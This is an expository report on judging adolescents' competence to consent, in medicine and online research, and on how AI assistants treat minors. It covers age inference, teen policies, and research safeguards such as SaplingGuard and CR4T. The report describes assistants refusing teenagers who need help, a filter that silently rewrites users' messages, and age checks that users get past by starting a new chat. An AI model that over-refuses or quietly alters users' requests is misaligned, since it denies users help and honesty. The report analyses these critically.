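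Assessors tend to agree well when they score the same structured interview. In the Ugandan study, two people independently scored 20 transcripts with an agreement coefficient of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Assessors are much less consistent when they rely on their own impressions. Hein and colleagues cite research in which experienced psychiatrists judged whether elderly patients could consent to a hypothetical trial. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.40 and 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These patients were elderly, but there is no obvious reason to expect psychiatrists to find teenagers easier to assess.

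*Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes a more extreme disagreement, in a study of 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention or behaviour disorders. The clinicians considered all 12 competent, whereas the MacCAT-CR interview found none of them competent. Twelve children are too few to show how often this happens, and because the interview has no fixed pass mark, the scores could also have been read too strictly. But a doctor who relied on either method alone would not have known that the other gave the opposite answer for every child.

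Clinical impressions may also depend on what the patient decides. Hein and colleagues cite research showing that doctors and researchers tend to consider a child competent when the child's choice matches their own idea of what is best. Assessors who do this are judging the decision instead of the child's competence, and may ask harder questions of a patient who refuses the recommended treatment than of one who accepts it.

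Parents are not a reliable check on these judgments either. In the Dutch research, they were more likely than the experts to judge their children competent. Hein and colleagues contrast this with a 1993 study of 120 young people having orthopaedic surgery. On average, health professionals in that study thought patients became competent at 10.3 years, while parents said 13.9. Parents know far more than a doctor about how their child behaves, but they usually see the child make decisions with parental help.

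### Competence tests without a meeting

Researchers who run anonymous online studies cannot interview every participant for 20 minutes, so they have had to look for quicker tests of competence. They need an alternative to parental consent partly because it is nearly impossible to verify online, and partly because teenagers may avoid a study of mental health or sexuality if they must ask their parents first. It remains uncertain whether such a test can legally replace a parent's consent to research in England, but the studies show what a short form can measure.

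Australian researchers were early users of the method. Li, Beames and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of COVID-19 on the lives and mental health*, required survey respondents aged 12 to 18 to pass a "Gillick Competency Task" before they could consent. Subotic-Kerry, Borchard and colleagues (2025), in *While they wait*, describe in more detail the test they used to survey 13- to 17-year-olds who had waited for mental health treatment. Respondents read an information sheet and answered four questions, each with three options, about what the research involved, who was running it, whether they had to finish the survey, and who would see their answers. They did not need a parent's consent. Of the 780 people who tried to enter, 52 failed the test.

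None of those questions covered benefits or risks. In *Consenting for themselves*, Loades, Willis and colleagues (2025) drew on the Australian approach but wrote questions closer to what an English assessor would want to know. Their example was Project Care UK, a study of a single online self-help session meant to teach young people to be kinder to themselves. Participants had to identify what the study was about, what they would do in it, how it might help them and what the risks were. Each question had four options. For risks, the right answer was that some questions could be upsetting, and the wrong answers included having to talk to someone about their feelings.

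The team interviewed 15 young people aged 13 to 15 by video. Each read the information sheet and chose answers, then described the study in response to open questions. This allowed Loades and colleagues to compare what participants could recognise on a list with what they could explain:

| | Explained all four aspects | Did not explain at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice answers correct | 3 | 4 |
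| At least one answer wrong | 0 | 8 |

Loades and colleagues emphasise that the two methods agreed for 11 of the 15 participants, but eight of those 11 failed both. Of the seven who passed the multiple-choice test, four had shown limited understanding of at least one aspect when they had to explain it themselves. If the open explanations are the better measure, four of the seven were wrongly passed and no one was wrongly failed. They also state in the discussion that most participants showed sufficient understanding by answering the questions correctly, but fewer than half answered all four correctly.

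These results may understate some participants' competence. Participants had read information about two studies, the interview study and Project Care UK, and some did not know which one the interviewer meant. This mostly affected the open question about the study's purpose, and answers matched better once the team gave clearer reminders. Loades and colleagues therefore expect more young people to pass in normal use. They may well be right, but 15 people are too few to estimate an error rate.

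Many participants liked the idea and described the process as empowering, and some thought the questions helped them check what they had read. Others felt under pressure. One boy said he was scared of getting the answers wrong, and another participant compared the exercise to a science test. A girl who chose the pseudonym Anna found it harder than she had expected and realised that she had taken in less than she thought. Such a test may therefore be useful even if nobody treats the result as final, because it can show people that they need to read the page again.

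Loades and colleagues also interviewed 12 parents of children aged 13 to 15. Some preferred an individual approach to what one called "flicking the switch at 16". Others wanted to keep the chance to talk a study over with their child. Several wanted to know who was running it, and they trusted the health service and schools to have checked it first. They disagreed about which topics were suitable. Some accepted mental health research, while others wanted to know about any study that touched on self-harm. One worried that the test would exclude young people who could make the decision but struggled with the wording.

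For ethical reasons, every young participant needed a parent's consent to be interviewed, so these views don't include those of teenagers who were unwilling to ask, for whom a competence test would matter most.

Other researchers combine online questions with an age rule. Huang, Moulds and colleagues (2025), in *Repetitive negative thinking in adolescence*, required all adolescents to pass a three-question Gillick task but still required parental consent for those aged 10 to 14. In the pilot trial reported in *An Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Program for Adolescents With Anxiety*, participants answered true-or-false and similar questions as they went through the consent information online. Those aged 15 to 17 could consent for themselves, but 13- and 14-year-olds needed a parent's consent even if the researchers thought them able to decide. Under this kind of rule, the test can stop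 an older teenager who has not understood from consenting, but passing it does not let a younger one consent alone.

An online test also cannot show who took it. After removing people who were ineligible or failed the competence test, Subotic-Kerry and colleagues had 688 responses left, and they judged 211 of these, almost a third, to be invalid or fraudulent. They looked for matching email addresses, postcodes and internet addresses, and for suspicious patterns of answers. The survey offered a voucher worth 20 Australian dollars, which gave people a reason to cheat.

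### The chance of passing by guessing

A person who knows nothing about a study can still pass a multiple-choice test by guessing. If she must answer all *k* questions correctly and each has *n* options, her chance of passing on one attempt is (1/*n*)^*k*. That is 1 in 256 for the British test, which has four questions with four options each, and 1 in 81 for the Australian test, which has four questions with three options each.

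Retries make it easier to pass a multiple-choice comprehension test by guessing, especially if the website shows which answers were wrong. Loades and colleagues suggest letting young people reread the information and try once more, because a wrong answer may come from poor concentration. *Missing assent*, a review of research ethics in HIV studies, describes an online study of 14- to 17-year-olds that allowed up to three attempts at four questions. If a test has *k* questions with *n* options each, a guesser who is told only that she failed, and who never repeats a combination, passes within *m* attempts with probability *m*/*n*^*k*. If the website marks each wrong answer, she can keep the right ones and change the others, and her chance rises to (*m*/*n*)^*k*.

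| Attempts at four questions | Four options each | Three options each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Two, without knowing which answers were wrong | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Two, knowing which answers were wrong | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Three, without knowing which answers were wrong | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Three, knowing which answers were wrong | 31.6% | 100% |

Marking the answers helps someone who wants to learn, but it can ruin the test. With three options and three attempts, someone who guesses a different option each time is certain to pass. A designer could avoid most of this problem by explaining the mistake and then asking a new question about the same point.

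Few real users know nothing, and someone who understands three of the four points but guesses the last has a 25% chance of passing the British test at the first attempt. If she knows which answer she guessed and changes it the second time, her chance over both attempts is 50%. She is a more worrying case than the pure guesser because the point she doesn't understand may be the one about risk. The results from the 15 interviews are consistent with this, since the four doubtful passes came from participants who picked the right option for all four points but could not explain at least one of them.

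The wording of the options can also help a guesser. Some young people told Loades and colleagues that some options were easier to dismiss than others. For the question about benefits, two of the wrong answers were that the study could teach participants to pass exams or to use a computer, which hardly anyone who had glanced at the page would choose. Participants also asked for options of similar length. The right answer was the longest in two of the four questions, so someone who chose the longest option for those two would have to guess only the other two, and would pass 1 time in 16.

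Participants suggested using open questions, which would make guessing much harder. But a person or a language model would then have to mark the answers, and the test would lose the simplicity that made it attractive for an anonymous website.

### Comprehension and maturity

Even an online test that nobody could pass by guessing would assess only part of the *Gillick* test. The British questions cover the nature of the decision and two kinds of consequence. They leave out what would happen if the person declined, which is Cobb's second step, and don't let her show how she weighs a possible benefit against a possible harm. In Appelbaum and Grisso's terms, a participant could also understand a risk without appreciating it. For example, she could correctly select "Some questions could be upsetting" without considering that she has felt suicidal this week and that the questions might make it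 worse.

This may not matter much for a low-risk study, because the activity takes one session and a participant who dislikes it can close the page. But a factual quiz could not test the maturity that Lord Scarman required for consent to contraceptive treatment.

The MacArthur interviews assess reasoning more directly, because they ask how the person reached her decision and how it would affect her. Hein and colleagues also found that in children the four abilities formed a single continuum, so a child who was strong in one tended to be strong in the others. Comprehension questions therefore provide some evidence about reasoning. But this tendency was found across a group of children, and it may not hold for a patient with an illness such as anorexia, whom a doctor most needs to assess correctly.

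Some critics think the interviews still give too much weight to rational argument. Hein and colleagues discuss the philosopher Louis Charland's objection that the interviews largely ignore emotions and the "pathological values" that some psychiatric disorders produce. Appelbaum replied that anyone who wants to add emotional capacity to the list should first show that assessing it is feasible. With children, the similar worry is that their values are immature. A 12-year-old may reason well from what she cares about now, then regret her decision when she comes to care about other things. If the experts in the Dutch study overlooked such immaturity, the interview would have appeared more accurate than it was.

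How well a young person decides also depends on the circumstances. Psychologists distinguish "cold" decisions, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" ones, made under strong emotion or pressure. Hein and colleagues note that decisions about joining research are usually cold, because the child hears the information more than once and can discuss it with her parents, while decisions about urgent or dangerous treatment can be hot. A teenager who does well in a quiet interview may decide differently at midnight after an argument, and neither a high score nor four correct answers can rule that out.

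A Spanish team has tried to measure maturity more directly with the Maturtest, which uses adolescents' reasoning about moral conflicts to estimate how mature they are in decisions about their health. *Design and Validation of an Instrument To Measure a Minor's Maturity* (Miquel, Esquerda and colleagues, 2019) describes the test and its use with 441 adolescents. *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments* reports that the team later compared results with the opinions of parents and paediatricians and found no correlation. The test may measure moral reasoning but miss the kind of maturity that medical decisions require, or the adults may be poor judges of that maturity. Without an independent measure of it, the researchers could not tell which.

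## How do AI assistants decide how to treat a young user today?

The companies behind the main AI assistants sort users by age and apply stricter rules to minors, mostly on particular topics. They use none of the interviews or quizzes that researchers have tested. No major service appears to have published a rule that distinguishes a 15-year-old who understands a decision from one who doesn't.

These rules affect many conversations. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots and nearly a third use them daily, according to 2025 Pew Research Center figures cited by An, Zhang and colleagues in *CR4T* (2026).

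These figures don't show how many minors bring serious decisions to an assistant, though An and colleagues say that teenagers increasingly ask chatbots for advice on personal and emotionally sensitive matters. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This figure is also broad, since it would include both a girl looking up the side effects of the pill and a boy revising for a chemistry test.

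### How services identify minors

ChatGPT is open to users from age 13, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. OpenAI uses both the date of birth a user gives and age inference, which is estimating from behaviour or text whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and how long her account has existed. The company admits the method is "not perfect".

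OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users get this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teen one. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), users whose age is uncertain also get the under-18 version until they show that they are adults.

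An adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage protections and stops predicting the user's age. A mature 17-year-old cannot use the appeal to ask for different treatment, because the check would only confirm that she is 17.

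Google opened its assistant to users aged 13 and over, and in 2025 began to admit younger children whose parents manage their accounts. In July 2025, it said it would estimate the ages of US account holders from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. An adult whom Google mistakes for a minor can submit an identity document or a selfie. The safeguards it added for teenagers include some against content about illegal or age-restricted substances.

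Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went further. In October 2025 it announced that from late November under-18s could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters, though they could still use other features, such as making stories. It planned to identify minors with its own age model and checks by outside companies, including Persona. Like the British ban on new private prescriptions of puberty blockers, this rule doesn't require anyone to assess what a particular 17-year-old understands.

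Closing one service to minors may not prevent the conversations that worry people. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policymakers gain little by distinguishing "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. It also finds that the scientific evidence on minors is limited.

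Anthropic's terms bar minors from Claude.ai, according to *Age Restriction and Minor Exclusion*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Other companies may build products for minors on Claude, but they must filter content by age and comply with children's privacy law, according to ConductAtlas' *Products Serving Minors*. In December 2025, Anthropic said that it disables accounts once it confirms that they belong to minors. The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT* reported that Anthropic was also working on a system to detect underage users.

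A 17-year-old who tells Claude her age may lose her account. This gives her a reason to hide her age, which Claude could otherwise use to adjust its answers. Under-16s similarly had a reason to avoid clinics when they lost confidentiality in 1985.

### The instructions to the models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, but it gives users' instructions less authority than OpenAI's. Some of OpenAI's rules may vary with characteristics of the user, such as age. Users cannot override these rules, so a teenager cannot get the model to set them aside by arguing well.

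In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The first of its four commitments is to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The others are to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to be transparent about expectations, and to treat teenagers as teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". The model should take extra care with several subjects:

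- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised roleplay
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

On these subjects, OpenAI wants teenagers to get stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek help offline. If there is imminent danger, the model should urge them to contact emergency or crisis services. According to the news site CW Pakistan, the model may not play a teenager's girlfriend or boyfriend, even in fiction, and should steer a teenager who asks how to get a "manly" physique away from steroids and extreme bulking. In August 2026 OpenAI said the updated rules also forbid the model to use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

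OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing the adult and teenage versions of ChatGPT, lists safety, helpfulness and "user autonomy" as what the model should balance for adults. The entry for teenagers adds protections against harmful topics and encouragement to seek real-world support, but does not mention autonomy. This doesn't mean that the model ignores what teenagers want, since most of their requests raise no safety question. But OpenAI has published no account of when a teenager's own decision should prevail on a sensitive subject.

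Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the company trains Claude to have. It says that Claude should by default treat a user as a fairly trusted adult, though Claude may still meet minors, for instance through other companies' apps. If explicit or implicit signs suggest that the user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers. However, it should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence.

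When a user's age is uncertain, OpenAI's default will therefore restrict some adults, while Anthropic's will treat some minors as adults. Both defaults resemble the presumptions that American courts use, except that the defaults concern age rather than capacity. Anthropic's choice makes sense on a service that admits only adults, but it is riskier in an app that teenagers use, where the model may have only indirect clues to a user's age.

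Leaving the model to judge a user's age also produces uneven results. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Claude did not check age consistently and that users could avoid a check by starting a new chat. Even when the checks worked, some answers were too complex, detailed or mature for teenagers. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat could open another and still get detailed information about harmful substances. Any judgment Claude formed about a young user's competence could also be lost when the user started a new chat.

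### What the rules depend on

The topic matters most in how an assistant treats a young user. A 14-year-old and a 40-year-old may get much the same explanation of photosynthesis, but not the same answer about an extreme diet. Sorting by topic partly resembles *Gillick*, which ties competence to a particular treatment. But a rule about dieting applies to every teenager who raises the subject, however well she understands it.

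OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't make their rules depend on a young user's maturity. OpenAI's principles set no age bands between 13 and 17, although the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, encouraged developers to be more protective with younger users. Google's separate arrangement for children under 13 requires a parent to manage the account and also doesn't distinguish among teenagers. The term "age-appropriate" allows Claude to treat a user who seems to be 17 differently from one who seems to be 12, but Askell and colleagues give no separate rules for the two.

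ChatGPT's treatment of a user changes abruptly at 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company notifies the user and any linked parent about a week beforehand, then turns off the teenage protections and ends the parent's controls. The user can turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but it does not restore all the earlier protections. The change is fairly close to the overnight end of parental control that Lord Fraser thought unrealistic, though parents never had complete control over a teenager's account.

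Parents can change some of a teenager's ChatGPT settings regardless of her maturity. The parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but cannot read the conversations. OpenAI alerts parents in certain serious situations, such as signs of possible self-harm, and in 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders and about accounts it has closed over violent threats. A 13-year-old can refuse to link accounts without anyone checking whether she understands what she is refusing.

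The alerts and the encouragement to seek help offline serve a purpose similar to Lord Fraser's condition that the doctor try to persuade the girl to involve her parents. But if she refused and Fraser's other conditions were met, the doctor could go ahead without her parents. OpenAI's principles have no provision for giving a competent teenager the same answer as an adult because she has good reasons for not involving her parents.

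ChatGPT for Teens comes closest to testing understanding in schoolwork. If a teenager seems to be trying to get out of an assignment, the system can redirect them to Study Mode, which takes them through the problem with guiding questions and checks what they have learned. OpenAI cites research showing that explaining material to oneself can improve comprehension. Study Mode resembles teach-back, so the product already has some of the features that an individual test would need. However, OpenAI uses it to help teenagers learn, and doing well in it does not change what the model will tell them about medicines.

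### Two systems that adapt to adolescents

Researchers have begun to build safeguards that go beyond a single under-18 setting. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SaplingGuard*, describe a system that builds a profile of each adolescent and uses it to change what reaches the assistant. It can work with any language model, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Each message passes through three components, which all run on a separate language model:

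1. The first updates the profile. It records fairly stable facts, such as age, school level, academic performance, family environment, peer influence and personality, along with the user's current topic and emotional state. It replaces a stable entry only when it has more confidence in the new one.
2. The second looks for risks. It searches 36 written rules for those that best match the message and the profile, with weights of 65% and 35%, then judges which of them really apply to the conversation.
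3. The third leaves a safe message alone. It rewrites a risky one to keep the legitimate purpose, and adds guidance for the assistant about how to answer.

The third component is instructed not to mention any rewriting, so a teenager could unknowingly receive an answer to a question she did not quite ask. This fits poorly with the transparency that OpenAI promises teenagers. A doctor who answered a different question without telling the patient would find it hard to establish consent.

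Tan and colleagues tested the system on 276 dialogues of three turns each. In each dialogue, the user starts innocently, introduces a mistaken or harmful idea, and then asks the assistant to endorse it. In one about academic pressure, the user might start by asking for revision tips and end by asking the assistant to agree that anyone who doesn't go to university will struggle to find a good job. The team ran the dialogues on nine language models with ten invented profiles of users aged 13 to 17. Another model scored the answers, and its scores matched those of human annotators on 98.8% of a sample.

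SaplingGuard reduced harmful answers from 17.1% to 5.3% on average. Without it, the rate rose from 9.7% on the first turn to 23.2% on the third, whereas with it the third-turn rate was 5.2%. Little of this improvement came from knowing about the user. In a separate comparison on one model, Llama-3.1-70B, the full system reduced the rate from about 18.4% to 5.3%, and a version without the user profile reduced it to 6.6%, so removing the profile lost only about a tenth of the benefit. The profile mattered more on the third turn, where the rate was 7.6% without it and 3.9% with it.

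The profile does not record whether the user understands a decision. Peer influence and family environment can affect whether she is choosing freely, which an assessor of Gillick competence would want to know, but SaplingGuard uses them to find risks. The test also could not reward deference, where the assistant acts on a user's own decision instead of withholding, redirecting or adding protection as it otherwise would. Every dialogue contains an idea that the assistant should resist, so a system that never deferred to a teenager could still score well. Tan and colleagues leave the wider trade-off between safety and usefulness to future work.

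An and colleagues worry instead that refusing to answer can itself harm a young person who needs help. Their system, CR4T (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers), checks the assistant's answer rather than the user's message. It first assigns the message to one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use, then rewrites the answer under that area's rules only if the answer is unsafe or amounts to a refusal. For substance use, the rules remove advice on obtaining, taking or hiding drugs, and call for non-judgmental health information and, where appropriate, a suggestion to seek support.

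The team collected 2,052 answers by giving 513 prompts to each of four language models. Most of the prompts came from two existing sets of safety tests for minors, and 20 were ordinary requests that needed no intervention. Before any rewriting, 237 answers were refusals and 25 were unsafe. CR4T turned 177 of these 262 answers, about 68%, into safe answers that did not refuse. Its success rate ranged from 34% to 96% across the models. Rewriting every answer worked less well, leaving 9.1% of all answers as refusals, compared with 3.8% when CR4T rewrote only the problem cases.

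Two other language models also rated the rewritten answers as more constructive and informative. The results are encouraging, but the classifier that judged safety was not designed for adolescents, and the team has not tested CR4T with adolescent users. The system adapts to the topic but not to the person, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old who send the same message get the same treatment. It does not measure whether either of them understands a decision.

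Its count of refusals is still useful, because a safeguard that checks only for harmful answers would miss most of the problem cases An and colleagues found. But many of the prompts are requests for things an assistant should not provide to any teenager, so the count does not show how often a model refused someone who could have made the decision herself. To measure that, researchers would have to assess the young people asking, but these prompts came from test sets.

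## What could an assistant observe in a conversation?

To apply an individual test, an assistant would have to infer from a conversation whether the user is a minor and how well she understands the decision she is making. These are easy to confuse, because a user who writes in a mature way can seem both older and better informed. But a 15-year-old can fully understand a treatment that an adult, whom English law presumes to have capacity, misunderstands. Researchers have tested the first inference directly, but most of the evidence on the second comes from related tasks, such as diagnosing pupils' mistakes in maths.

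### Detecting a minor from dialogue

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, describe a system that estimates whether a speaker is under 18 from the text of a conversation alone, without account details, identity documents or photographs. It runs on an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and restricts what the model may count as evidence. It works in four steps:

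1. It decides whether to estimate age at all. It should go ahead only if the request it receives concerns the age, school stage or minor-related risk of the speaker, or of another participant whom the request identifies. One mention of school, family or strong emotion is not enough, though several weak signs that fit together may be.
2. It ties each clue to a person. A user who mentions her brother's exams, remembers being 14 or quotes someone else has given no evidence that she is a minor. Each piece of direct evidence must be a short quotation, or nearly one, that a reviewer can find in the conversation.
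3. It weighs clues that conflict. Strong ones, such as a school assignment or a settled adult responsibility, take priority. Weak ones, such as family conflict or a way of writing, count only if several of them agree and nothing stronger contradicts them.
4. It labels the speaker a minor or an adult and gives a confidence score. If the evidence is insufficient, the answer is "not a minor".

The last step defaults to "adult" because the experiment allowed only two labels, with no "don't know" option. Zhang and colleagues explain that this label means only that the conversation does not support calling the speaker a minor, and does not verify that she is an adult. They suggest that a real service could instead ask her for clarification or apply a cautious policy, as OpenAI does when it gives users of uncertain age the under-18 version of ChatGPT.

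The team built a benchmark of 8,328 Chinese conversations, which are largely synthetic. They generated 4,338 from real, anonymised requests for psychological help, and 3,990 from the topics of school textbooks, adult courses and examinations. The final test used 1,665 conversations in which nobody stated an age or school stage directly, and half of the speakers were minors. The team compared the full system with the same Gemini model answering a detailed prompt:

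| | Direct prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.882 | 0.957 |
| F1 score for minors | 0.856 | 0.920 |
| Share of minors it identified | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Share of "minor" labels that were correct | 83.2% | 93.6% |

Average precision, which measures how well the confidence scores rank minors above adults, rose by 7.60 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines the last two rows, rose by 6.37. Most of the improvement came from mistaking fewer adults for minors. The rates imply that the full system mistook about 50 of the 832 adults for minors, compared with about 150 for the direct prompt. It still missed about 80 of the 833 minors, compared with about 98 for the direct prompt.

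These are good results for a small model from 2025, but the conversations may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. In the half of the benchmark that came from textbooks and courses, the label depended on the material, so the system could do well by recognising schoolwork, which a 15-year-old asking about contraception may not mention.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 50 adults aged 20 to 30 to judge 40 conversations, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. The adults were right 72.6% of the time on average. In three runs on the same conversations, the system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65%, so it had no clear advantage over an ordinary reader. On the five borderline conversations, the adults were right 54.8% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Some conversations probably contain too little information for anyone to tell.

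### When a teenager writes like an adult

Writing style can mislead a model about a writer's age, even when the model can compare several writers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which student had written which. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and was content with life but unsure about being happy. Claude Fable 5 matched that answer to the right student in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42, and usually attributed the answer to the 28-year-old.

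When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, the best model came within three years of the person's true age, or gave a range that included it, only a third of the time. For five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong.

Lee chose the three texts because they contradict the stereotype, so the study can't show how often models make this mistake with ordinary writing. But it does concern the kind of teenager for whom an individual test would matter most. If an assistant takes a thoughtful 17-year-old for an adult, it treats her like a minor who has passed the test, although nobody has checked what she understands. It would do the same for a 17-year-old who writes equally well but has misunderstood the decision.

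Hearing a user's voice may not be enough for an assistant to estimate their age reliably. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that speech contained some information about children's ages, but not enough for the models tested to identify under-13s or under-18s at the error rates the researchers had set. On one set of recordings, Gemini's estimates were wrong by 1.5 years on average, while guessing seven for every child would have been wrong by 1.1.

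### Signs of the four abilities

A user's age says little about whether she understands a particular decision. For that, an assistant would need evidence of the four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso's interviews assess. Each can leave some trace in text, especially if the assistant asks the right question, but something else can imitate it:

| Ability | What text could show | A question that might elicit it | What could imitate it |
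|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She explains the treatment and its risks correctly in new words | "How would you explain this to a friend who had never heard of it?" | Rewording the assistant's last message |
| Appreciation | She connects a risk or benefit to facts about her own life | "Which of these risks matters most for you, and why?" | Saying "I know it could happen to me" because that is plainly the expected answer |
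| Reasoning | She compares options by their consequences, and can say what would change her mind | "What would make you choose the other option?" | A list of pros and cons from a website, or reasons she found after deciding |
| Expressing a choice | She states one decision and keeps to it unless something relevant changes | "What have you decided to do?" | Agreeing with whatever the assistant seems to favour |

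Appreciation is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant that she wants to start the combined contraceptive pill, and mentions that she sees zigzag lines before her headaches. The assistant explains that the pill can raise the risk of stroke, and that doctors avoid it for patients who have migraines with aura. When it asks her to put the main risk in her own words, she writes, "It can make a stroke more likely, especially if you get migraines with aura." When it asks whether any of this applies to her, she replies, "No, strokes are for old people. I just get headaches."

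Her first answer would earn full marks in a comprehension quiz, but her second suggests that she isn't applying the risk to herself. But she may not know that zigzag lines can be an aura, in which case the assistant's explanation was incomplete. The assistant should tell her that hers may be one and ask again. If she then wants to ask a doctor about a different pill, she can appreciate the risk. If she still insists that only old people have strokes, she probably doesn't appreciate it.

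The assistant could notice this problem only because she had mentioned the zigzag lines. If she had left them out, her "No" would have looked the same as a correct answer from a girl who never has migraines.

Assistants do not usually ask questions to check a user's understanding unless prompted. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of answers about cancer surgery, found that no chatbot checked the patient's understanding or prompted questions, except that ChatGPT once offered to help the patient understand a pathology result. Assistants could be designed to ask, since researchers have built tutoring systems that question students about what they know.

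*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) sets out rules for one such system, which probes students' understanding of introductory physics. Students must commit to a single prediction before explaining it, because otherwise they list possibilities without taking a position. If an answer looks pasted or relies on textbook language, the system asks for it again without physics terms, at most twice in a conversation. Asking for an answer without technical terms would also suit a medical conversation, and resembles teach-back. Requiring a commitment needs more care. A physics student loses nothing by committing to a wrong prediction, but a teenager pressed for a decision by an assistant may feel she has to defend it.

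Users may also decline to answer an assistant's questions. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes two students who asked a tutoring agent whether their script was correct so far. The agent responded by asking what other quantities they needed to set. They ignored the question and repeated that they wanted to know about their time step. An assessor could take that for a lack of understanding, but they may just have wanted an answer. In the study, students who had made more progress on the task also tended to explain the ideas better, but the correlation was only 0.40, so what someone says about a subject only partly indicates what they can do with it.

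### How well models judge understanding and capacity

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can judge a minor's competence to make a decision. In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) consider how models could explain treatment to children and record their concerns. They accept that a model might in theory help to assess Gillick competence, but leave the assessment to clinicians because such judgments are nuanced and legally protected.

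Studies of AI in medical consent mostly measure whether patients learn something. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial in which patients who could question GPT-3.0 understood the risks of a heart examination better than patients who had only the usual conversation with a doctor. The model did not have to judge what anyone had understood, and a model that explains risks well is not necessarily good at assessing understanding.

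The closest evidence on capacity concerns adults. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. For each person, a board of three specialists had recommended full guardianship, a lesser measure or no measure. The models read a summary of each case and chose among the same options. Their agreement with the board, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and the most accurate model matched the board's recommendation in 86.3% of cases.

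The models did much worse on one type of intermediate case. Turkish law lets adults who cannot manage their affairs because of age, disability or serious illness ask for a guardian themselves. When the board had recommended this, the models matched its recommendation only about 30% of the time and often recommended compulsory guardianship instead. The comparison was partly unfair because the summaries did not record whether the person had asked for a guardian, but Aydogan and colleagues also think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities a person still had. A similar tendency would be a serious fault in a *Gillick* assessment, where the borderline cases are the ones that need an individual test.

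The models were also given much better information than a chatbot would have. Doctors had already examined each person, and two specialists had turned the findings into a standard summary. An assistant talking to a teenager would have to obtain the findings itself.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three older models 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, six of them on capacity to consent. The models' initial agreement with a panel of five physicians was poor, with kappas of 0, 0.14 and 0.32. After the researchers refined the prompts, the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. The researchers refined the prompts until the number of disagreements stopped falling and reported results for the same 44 cases, so the improved figures probably overstate how well the models would do on new ones.

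One of their cases involved a nine-year-old with a broken elbow whose teacher had brought her to hospital. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could operate because surgery was in her best interests. When the researchers reworded the question to ask about consent and authority, it answered no, because she was a minor and therefore lacked capacity. The second answer may well be right for a nine-year-old, but the model reached it by applying an age rule. An assistant that applied the same rule to a 15-year-old would not consider what she understood.

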